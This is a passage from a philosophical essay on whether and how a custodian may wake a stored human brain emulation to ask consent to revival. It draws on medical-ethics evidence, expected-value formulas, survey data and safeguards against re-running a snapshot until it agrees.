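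Other survivors mostly agree with Rubin. Gerrek describes a 2006 study by Brewster and colleagues, who interviewed people two to nine years after flame injuries covering an average of 61 percent of the body. All thought that informed consent had been unrealistic at first, and that they had become capable of it as they came to understand their injuries. None thought ending treatment would have been right in their own case. Two thought the decision belonged to the patient, though they wanted doctors to discourage ending treatment. *Medical Decision Making in the Burn Unit* (Gerrek, Lambrix and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with five more survivors, all of whom had struggled for weeks or months to make informed decisions of their own.

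This evidence is thin. Only five of the twenty people who qualified for the 2022 study took part, and the angriest may have stayed away. Nobody can interview the patients who died. The survivors had also been through shock, surgery and heavy medication, whereas Marta might wake with a clear head. The survivors' accounts still give a good reason to doubt that a person who can repeat the facts back to an assessor has taken them in.

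Adapting to a new kind of life takes even longer. Karen Ethans, a Canadian rehabilitation physician, says that most participants in her group's study of long-standing spinal injuries had at first wished to die, and that none still wished to once they had adjusted. She thinks people need at least two years to adjust to a serious neurological disability.

Locked-in syndrome leaves people fully conscious but usually able to move only their eyes. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey in which 35.8 percent of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment in that condition, and another 38.9 percent were unsure. But in a survey of 65 people with the syndrome, 72 percent said they were happy and 7 percent wished for euthanasia, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. In *Quality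 of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, nearly three-quarters of the 39 patients followed over six years reported a stable or improved quality of life. Another 28 dropped out of contact, though they had resembled the rest at the start.

One result in the survey of 65 makes it harder to argue Marta out of a refusal. Most respondents were happy, but 58 percent wouldn't want resuscitation if their hearts stopped, so people can value the life they have and still not want to be brought back to it.

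Not everyone adapts, either. *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome* found that survivors in poor condition were the least likely to approve of their intensive care afterwards, especially after a stroke. Even where approval is common, *A study of the opinions of Swedish healthcare personnel regarding acceptable outcome* argues against counting it as a form of consent, because patients may have adjusted their expectations. Patients who are asked early also don't all answer as Bowers did. *The value of uncertainty in critical illness?* describes a man who was quadriplegic and dependent on a ventilator after a fall. Staff asked him soon after surgery, while he had capacity, and he chose full treatment, including resuscitation.

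No fixed length suits everyone. An hour could be intolerable for someone who dreads being run, and two years might barely be enough for someone trying to find out whether she can live as software. The custodian can't know beforehand which describes Marta, but she can tell him once she is awake. So the part of the run she hasn't agreed to should last only as long as it takes to ask whether she will stay, and any extension should be up to her. She might choose an hour, then a week, then a trial year, with her advocate asking again at the end of each.

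The stopping rule would therefore limit the trust, not Marta. If she says stop and confirms that she means the run, the run ends. If she wants more time, she gets it. If she is too confused to decide within, say, an hour, the operators pause her and the panel considers whether a longer recovery is likely to help. This costs the trust much more than a ten-minute interview would. Marta could also drift from one extension to the next without ever deciding, but that seems better than ending her because a timer ran out.

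### Asking until one run agrees

A custodian who doesn't like Marta's refusal can end the run, load the same snapshot and ask again. The newly loaded Marta won't know that she has already refused, whereas Cowart could at least remember what he had told his doctors.

Suppose she would agree in one run out of ten, because the interviewer was kinder that time or because of random noise in the emulation. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one yes in *n* runs is

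1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 52 percent for seven runs and 90 percent for 22. (If the emulation had no randomness and the interviewer repeated himself exactly, she would give the same answer every time, but he could easily change a few words.) The custodian could then publish a genuine recording of a calm and well-informed Marta accepting the offer.

The recording would be nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose that 20 percent of stored people are refusers, who say yes in only 10 percent of runs, and that the rest say yes in 90 percent. The custodian keeps asking each person until she agrees or he reaches his limit, and reports only the yes:

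| Most runs per person | Chance that a refuser says yes at least once | Share of reported yeses that come from refusers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 27% | 6.4% |
| 7 | 52% | 11.5% |
| 22 | 90% | 18.4% |

If each person is run only once, a yes is good evidence that the person isn't a refuser. But if each can be run up to 22 times, an outsider who hears that Marta agreed learns almost nothing, because the chance that she is a refuser is still close to 20 percent, the share of refusers in the whole group.

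The simplest safeguard is for the panel to set a limit beforehand of one run, with a second only if the first fails for technical reasons. Whoever decides whether it failed shouldn't know what she answered. Somebody other than the trust should also log every time anyone loads the file. But the log can't record a run on a machine that isn't connected to it, so the file itself needs protection.

Christiano's proposal addresses this by combining a person's code with the code of their virtual home and applying indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that others can run it but can't read or alter its workings. Any unprotected copies would then have to be deleted. At present, obfuscation slows a program by a factor of roughly ten billion. Christiano wouldn't be surprised if better methods eventually cut this to a factor of two, but thinks a factor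 of 10,000 is also plausible.

Obfuscation alone doesn't prevent repeated asking. Christiano points out that an attacker could save a snapshot of him and try a billion different inputs until he responded as the attacker wanted. So he adds what he calls a right to a single timeline. A small tamper-resistant device holds a secret key and a counter. For each message to the person, the device signs the message together with the current count, then raises the count by one. The protected program accepts a message only if the signature is valid and the number is the next one it expects. To try a new message on an earlier snapshot, an attacker would need it signed with an old number, which the device won't do. A trusted third party could do the signing instead.

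*One-Time Programs*, a post on a cryptography blog, discusses a related tool, an encrypted program that its maker can send to someone else to run on an untrusted computer. The program is meant to be used only once.

Marta's file has sat unprotected on the trust's disks for forty years, so neither method would help her unless the trust destroyed every other copy, which an outsider would find hard to verify. A strict counter could also work against her. If she refused but asked to be woken once bodies became available, it would block a fresh conversation with the original snapshot. It would be better for the panel to hold the key and authorise a new run when her instructions call for one.

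A custodian may have honest reasons to ask more than once. A power failure might end the run before she has answered. The custodian might also want to know whether her answer is stable, and could plan five runs, publish all of them, and accept a yes only if at least four runs produce it. With the figures above, a refuser would pass this test about once in 2,000 times, while 92 percent of the others would pass. But the trust would have to wake five Martas. Several of them might choose to live, and the trust would then have to support them all or end people who had just accepted its offer. Asking the same Marta again the next day is a much gentler test, though she may repeat her answer just to be consistent. Volunteers who had agreed before their scans to repeated runs could show how much answers vary in general.

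### Whose answer it is

If Marta says yes, she can carry on. She will herself live the life she agreed to, and she can change her mind later, so it hardly matters that another run might have refused. Similarly, a surgeon whose patient consents on Tuesday doesn't need to find out whether she might have said no on Monday after a bad night.

A refusal is harder to interpret, because the file is still there and the Marta in it has never heard the offer. If the run and the snapshot are the same person, then she has refused and forgotten. If a patient forgot that she had refused an operation, a decent doctor wouldn't ask her again every morning until she agreed. But the woman who ran for an hour arguably became a separate person, with no more right to refuse for the snapshot than one twin has to refuse for the other. Her refusal would then be only evidence of how the snapshot would answer, though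 far better evidence than a proxy model could provide, since any new run would begin with the same memories and values.

Either way, the custodian should treat a properly conducted no as binding for the unchanged snapshot. Time alone doesn't release him, because the file hasn't changed. As with an old directive, a change in the world may release him if it removes the reason she gave. If she refused because she would have no body, for example, the panel could reconsider once good artificial bodies existed. If she gave no reason, the refusal should stand indefinitely. She may then miss a life she would have accepted a century later, but otherwise the custodian could always find some new development as grounds to ask her again.

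Marta is the best person to settle this, so the interviewer should ask her before the run ends whether anyone may wake her again, and if so when and for what. He should also ask what she means by "never". Monica Gerrek, the hospital ethicist who wrote about Rubin, told Hutchinson about a man who had written on envelopes and scraps of paper that he never wanted to be on a ventilator. His daughter couldn't tell whether he knew he might need one for only a day or two. He recovered without it, and when she asked him what to do if it happened again, he told her to say yes to the ventilator.

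People also misjudge their own limits, sometimes repeatedly. Rubin told Gerrek that she wouldn't want to live with quadriplegia. Gerrek pointed out that she had once thought the same about living with burns like hers, and Rubin admitted that she didn't know. An interviewer could tell Marta about this exchange and ask whether it makes her want to leave the question open. If she still says never, the custodian can take that as her answer.

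If the recording shows that she was confused or that the interviewer misled her, her no doesn't settle whether to restore her, but the trust may still learn a good deal from it about waking her again. If she couldn't follow the offer but begged throughout for the run to stop, the trust has strong evidence that she minds being run, and she might still mind with a better interviewer.

Anyone who does wake her a second time should tell her at the start that she has refused before, and show her the record. Seeing it may lead her to defer to her earlier answer instead of thinking the question through again, but without it she would be deciding with less information about herself than the person asking has.

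## Choosing when the person's wishes remain uncertain

Suppose the trust has found no directive, its proxy model gives only a rough estimate, and no technician can read an answer from the file. The panel that authorises runs can leave Marta in storage, restore her outright, or allow a consultation run. One way to choose is to estimate how good or bad each outcome would be for her and weight that value by the outcome's likelihood.

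### Comparing the three courses

Let *p* be the chance that Marta would refuse restoration. Let *B* be the benefit of restoration if she wants it, *H* the harm of restoration if she doesn't, and *h* the harm of a short run to someone who would refuse restoration. Storage is worth 0, since she experiences nothing there. Assume for now that she answers accurately when somebody asks. The expected values are then:

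restoring = (1 − p)B − pH

asking = (1 − p)B − ph

A willing Marta gains B either way, because after a yes the run simply continues. An unwilling Marta gets a whole unwanted life if the trust restores her, but only an unwanted ten minutes if it asks. So asking beats restoring whenever h is smaller than H and there is any chance of a refusal. Asking beats storage only while (1 − p)B is larger than ph, which means while p is below

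B / (B + h)

Suppose B is 10, H is 20 and h is 4. Asking is then better than storage when p is below 10/14, or about 0.71. These values might suit someone who objects to living on. For someone who objects to being run, h might also be 20, so the threshold falls to 10/30, or about 0.33, and asking is no better than restoring.

In the earlier example, a fifth of stored people would refuse restoration. If a proxy model that is right 80 percent of the time predicts that Marta would refuse, p rises from 0.2 to 0.5. When h is 4, both figures are below 0.71, so the panel should allow the consultation whatever the model predicts. Even a model that is right 90 percent of the time would raise p only to 0.69. When h is 20, the 80 percent model's prediction of refusal raises p above 0.33, and the panel should leave Marta in storage. A proxy model of this quality therefore affects the decision only if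 a short run would be very bad for a refuser, so the trust would do better to predict Marta's answer to the waking question than to the restoration question.

The panel won't know which kind of refuser Marta would be. If a quarter of refusers object to being run at all, as in the example of a thousand stored minds, the average h is 8 and the threshold is 0.56. Asking is then still the better choice after a predicted refusal, but only by a small margin.

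| Chance of refusal | Value of asking if h = 4 | If h = 8 | If h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | −4.4 | −14 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the quantities. The threshold depends only on the ratio of h to B, so the panel doesn't need to put a figure on the value of a life. But it does have to judge whether an unwanted waking would be, say, half as bad for someone who refuses as a second life would be good for someone who wants one. This is hard because the panel must compare what Marta would gain if she were willing with what she would suffer if she were unwilling, and the file contains at most one of these two versions of her.

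### Wrong answers and lost files

Suppose fear or shock leads one refuser in ten to say yes, and one willing person in ten to say no. With h at 4, the value of asking becomes

0.9(1 − p)B − p(0.9h + 0.1H)

and the threshold drops from 0.71 to 0.62. Restoring outright now beats asking when p is below about 0.065, because the willing people who wrongly say no lose more than the few refusers are spared. This is an uncomfortable result, since it means that the surer the panel is of a yes, the less reason it has to ask for one. But the formula gives no value to Marta making the decision herself, which many people would care about even if they were certain to accept.

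The formulas also assume that a willing person loses nothing by being interviewed. If every willing person lost 4 of her 10 points, asking and restoring would be equally good when p is 0.2, even if everyone answered accurately. H is high only if leaving is hard. If a restored Marta knew she could stop the run whenever she liked, restoring her would be much like asking her.

Storage has so far counted as 0, as if leaving her there were final, but the panel can also ask later. If *r* is the chance of losing the file in the meantime, asking later is worth

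(1 − r)[(1 − p)B − ph]

If p is 0.2, h is 4 and the chance of loss over ten years is 5 percent, waiting that long lowers the value of asking from 7.2 to 6.84. The wait might still be worthwhile if it improved something. If ten years of trials with volunteers cut h from 4 to 2, asking afterwards would be worth 7.22, almost the same as asking now. When asking has a negative value, the risk of loss gives the panel no reason to hurry, because it wouldn't wake her.

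### What surveys can tell a custodian about p

Waite and Spencer (2022), in *The promise of scientific immortality*, report a YouGov survey of 5,153 British adults in which 13 percent said they would like to be frozen after death and revived centuries later, and 77 percent disagreed. If the trust set p at 0.77, it would leave everyone in storage, even if h were 4.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. In the same survey, 19 percent wanted to live forever if scientists could arrange it. When YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?* described people who stopped ageing, chose their body's age and kept their mental abilities, 41 percent said yes and 42 percent said no. Marta's wishes about a virtual life or a robot body could differ just as much. *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025), a study of young Chinese people, found that they judged physical immortality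 most harshly and had mixed reactions to digital immortality.

People respond more favourably to questions about uploading than to questions about freezing, though the surveys are hard to compare. *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 Dubai residents about moving a person's consciousness into an avatar to achieve immortality, in which 34.9 percent were in favour, 35.2 percent were against and the rest were neutral. But the question was about what people would like in an ideal future Dubai, and someone can want a technology to exist without wanting to use it. Studies of moral approval have a similar limitation. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and Francis, 2023) cites research in which people who feared death more were more likely to approve of mind uploading, but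 approval isn't a wish to be uploaded, so the trust can't treat Marta's fear of death as a sign that she would say yes.

Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked 128 people whether they would upload if their bodies were dying, a situation closer to Marta's. They found that 38 percent would, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in a 2020 survey. The 128 had first watched clips about two uploaded characters, from a television comedy and a video game, and without a control group, the influence of the clips is unknown. Offered a choice between living forever and a fixed term of extra life whose length they could set, 41 percent chose the fixed term, over a third chose immortality and about a quarter wanted neither. Some feared a "life sentence" with no way to die. If a custodian assumed that everyone who rejects immortality would refuse restoration,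 they would wrongly rule out many people who might accept it if they could end it.

The larger problem is that Marta paid for storage and most of these people never would. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) covered nearly 1,500 people and found that 20 percent were interested in cryopreservation, though only 6 percent intended to have it. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) found that 20.1 percent of 249 adults had signed up or were interested. Both teams work for organisations that promote the practice, and the American team recruited through classified advertisements that mentioned "brain freezing". Even if the figures are right, they don't give a value for p. Marta belongs with the interested fifth, and the other four-fifths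 include people who had never considered cryopreservation or only thought it too expensive. In the American survey, 39 percent gave cost as a reason for not having signed up.

People who have arranged to be preserved are a better comparison, but they disagree about uploading. In Frozen Futures' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, about half of the cryonicists who responded thought that a simulation made by destructively scanning their brain would be them in the ways that matter. Among the 22 practitioners whom McKenzie and colleagues surveyed, 73 percent at least leaned towards counting emulation as genuine revival, and 23 percent leaned against. Neither figure gives p directly, because someone can think that the woman who wakes would be a stranger and still be glad for the stranger to live. But such doubts could make a short run worse. One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation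 of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to learn what it was running on.

None of these surveys asked whether people would mind being woken for ten minutes to answer a question, so a custodian has no data on how many people would object to being run. There may also be no single p, because Marta could easily refuse one offer and accept another. In the American survey, 44 percent said they would be significantly more likely to sign up if they could specify the conditions of their revival. If the trust surveys its living customers, it should describe the offer it would make.

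### Whether waiting is the safe choice

When the panel can't estimate p, it might risk the mistake that it can correct later. The US Supreme Court used this reasoning in 1990 in the case of Nancy Cruzan, a woman in a persistent vegetative state whose parents wanted to end her tube feeding. The court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of her wishes before the feeding could stop. According to the majority opinion in *Cruzan SC*, a wrong decision to continue treatment preserves the status quo, and a later event, such as a medical advance, may correct it or soften its effects, but a wrong decision to withdraw treatment can't be corrected.

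Justice William Brennan replied in his dissent that, for the patient, a mistake in either direction is irrevocable, since nobody can undo years of unwanted treatment. His objection is weaker against keeping Marta in storage, where she has no experiences to regret, than against running her for a consultation, which the trust couldn't undo by erasing the record. So the court's reasoning favours storage for Marta more clearly than it favoured treatment for Cruzan.

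But a custodian can undo the decision to wait only while Marta's file lasts, and only if he is prepared to wake her one day. If the panel meets every ten years and always postpones the question because it can reconsider later, it will never wake anybody. If the chance of losing the file is 1 percent each year, the file has a 67 percent chance of lasting forty years and a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. If Marta would have said yes, these postponements will have deprived her of a second life.

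The panel should therefore record what it is waiting for, such as a survey of customers or the results of trials with volunteers, and set a date for deciding. Once it no longer expects to learn anything useful, it should leave her in storage only if p or h is high enough to justify that.

### Harming someone to benefit her

Suppose restoration would give Marta a thousand good years, so the panel sets B at 1,000. Even if h is 20, asking beats storage until p reaches 0.98. So the panel should wake her even when she is almost certain to be horrified, because of the small chance that she would be delighted.

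People who think Marta has a right not to be run without her permission will object to the calculation itself, whatever numbers it uses. In their view, no benefit is large enough to outweigh a refusal. Malette's doctor couldn't have defended himself by showing that she had an unusually good life ahead of her.

This is convincing when the custodian knows of a refusal, but the panel doesn't know whether Marta would refuse. A right can't forbid every small risk of violating it, because then ambulance crews couldn't treat unconscious strangers. A custodian who believes in such a right still has to decide what chance of an objection is too high, though he won't accept a higher chance just because the benefit is greater. He might refuse to run anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of objecting to being run at all. In the example of a thousand stored minds, 5 percent objected, so he would leave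 Marta in storage unless he had evidence that she was unusually willing.

In a 1999 article about whether parents can wrong a child by creating it, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave a more specific reason for caution. She distinguished harming someone to save them from a greater harm from harming them to provide what she called a pure benefit, a good that doesn't prevent or remove any harm. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to pull him out of danger, but not to give him a superb memory, even if the memory would be worth more to him than an unbroken arm.

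In Shiffrin's best-known example, a rich man wants to share his wealth with people on a neighbouring island. They are already comfortable, and he has no way to ask them. He flies over and drops cubes of gold, taking care to miss everyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The gold is worth millions and the injured man may be better off overall, but Shiffrin still thinks the donor owes him an apology and compensation.

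Whether this counts against waking Marta depends on whether restoration is more like the rescue or the gold. She isn't suffering in storage and will be no worse off next year, so restoring her looks like the gold. But most people think death is a terrible harm without supposing that the dead suffer. If Marta wanted to go on living and cancer stopped her, giving her life back looks much more like a rescue. If she thought her life was complete at sixty-one, there was nothing to rescue her from. The panel can't apply the distinction because it doesn't know what she wanted.

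Shiffrin also considered the defence that a child would have consented if somebody could have asked, but doubted it for several reasons. A child who is never created suffers no harm, whereas life can bring severe harm and is hard to leave. The parents also have no individual whose character could guide their guess. The last reason doesn't apply to Marta. The difficulty of leaving is also less of a problem for a consultation run than for outright restoration, provided that she can stop the run at once and doesn't object to being run at all.

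### One person or a thousand

The benefits and harms considered so far are all ones that Marta herself could experience. If the panel takes a risk for Marta and it turns out badly, it can at least tell her that it did so for her sake. People take such risks for others fairly often, as when a father agrees to a dangerous operation for his daughter.

A policy of waking all thousand people is harder to defend in this way. With the earlier figures, the 800 who want restoration gain a total of 8,000 points. The 200 refusers lose 1,600, including 1,000 lost by the 50 who object to any run. The average is 6.4 per person, the same as for Marta alone with h at 8, but the gains and losses go to different people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a whole society as if it were one person, who can accept a loss in one part of life for a gain in another. The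 fifty could object to the trust's policy on the same grounds.

The trust could reply that it made the same bet for each of them. Before anyone woke, it had no more reason to expect a refusal from one person than from another, and each bet was good on the evidence. If it may wake Marta for her own sake, it's hard to see why having 999 other files should change that.

This reply is strong if the risk is like a lottery that anyone might lose, but each snapshot probably already contains whatever will make that person welcome or dread being woken. Someone who had dreaded it for years before her scan never had an 80 percent chance of being pleased. The 80 percent describes what the trust knew about her, and she could fairly say that being woken was always going to be bad for her. Marta could fairly say the same if she objects, so a custodian who finds this complaint decisive should also hesitate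 to wake a single person.

Larger numbers do make a practical difference. A custodian with one file can reasonably hope that its owner won't mind, but a custodian with a thousand can be almost certain that some owners will. He can, however, start with the people least likely to object. Suppose the worst case, in which h is 20 for every refuser. If he woke only the 680 people whom the proxy model expects to accept, he would spare 160 refusers but leave 160 willing people in storage, who would have a complaint of their own. The total value would still rise from 4,000 to 5,600, because an unwanted run does twice as much harm as a wanted life does good.

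He could also start by waking a hundred people chosen at random. If about twenty refused, he would know the refusal rate for the rest to within roughly eight percentage points, and he could stop if it was much higher than he had expected. But the first hundred would be taking a risk partly for the benefit of everyone after them, which none of them had agreed to. It would be fairer to begin with people who had left permission to be woken. Their answers would be less useful for deciding about Marta, since they are probably keener to return than people who left the page blank.
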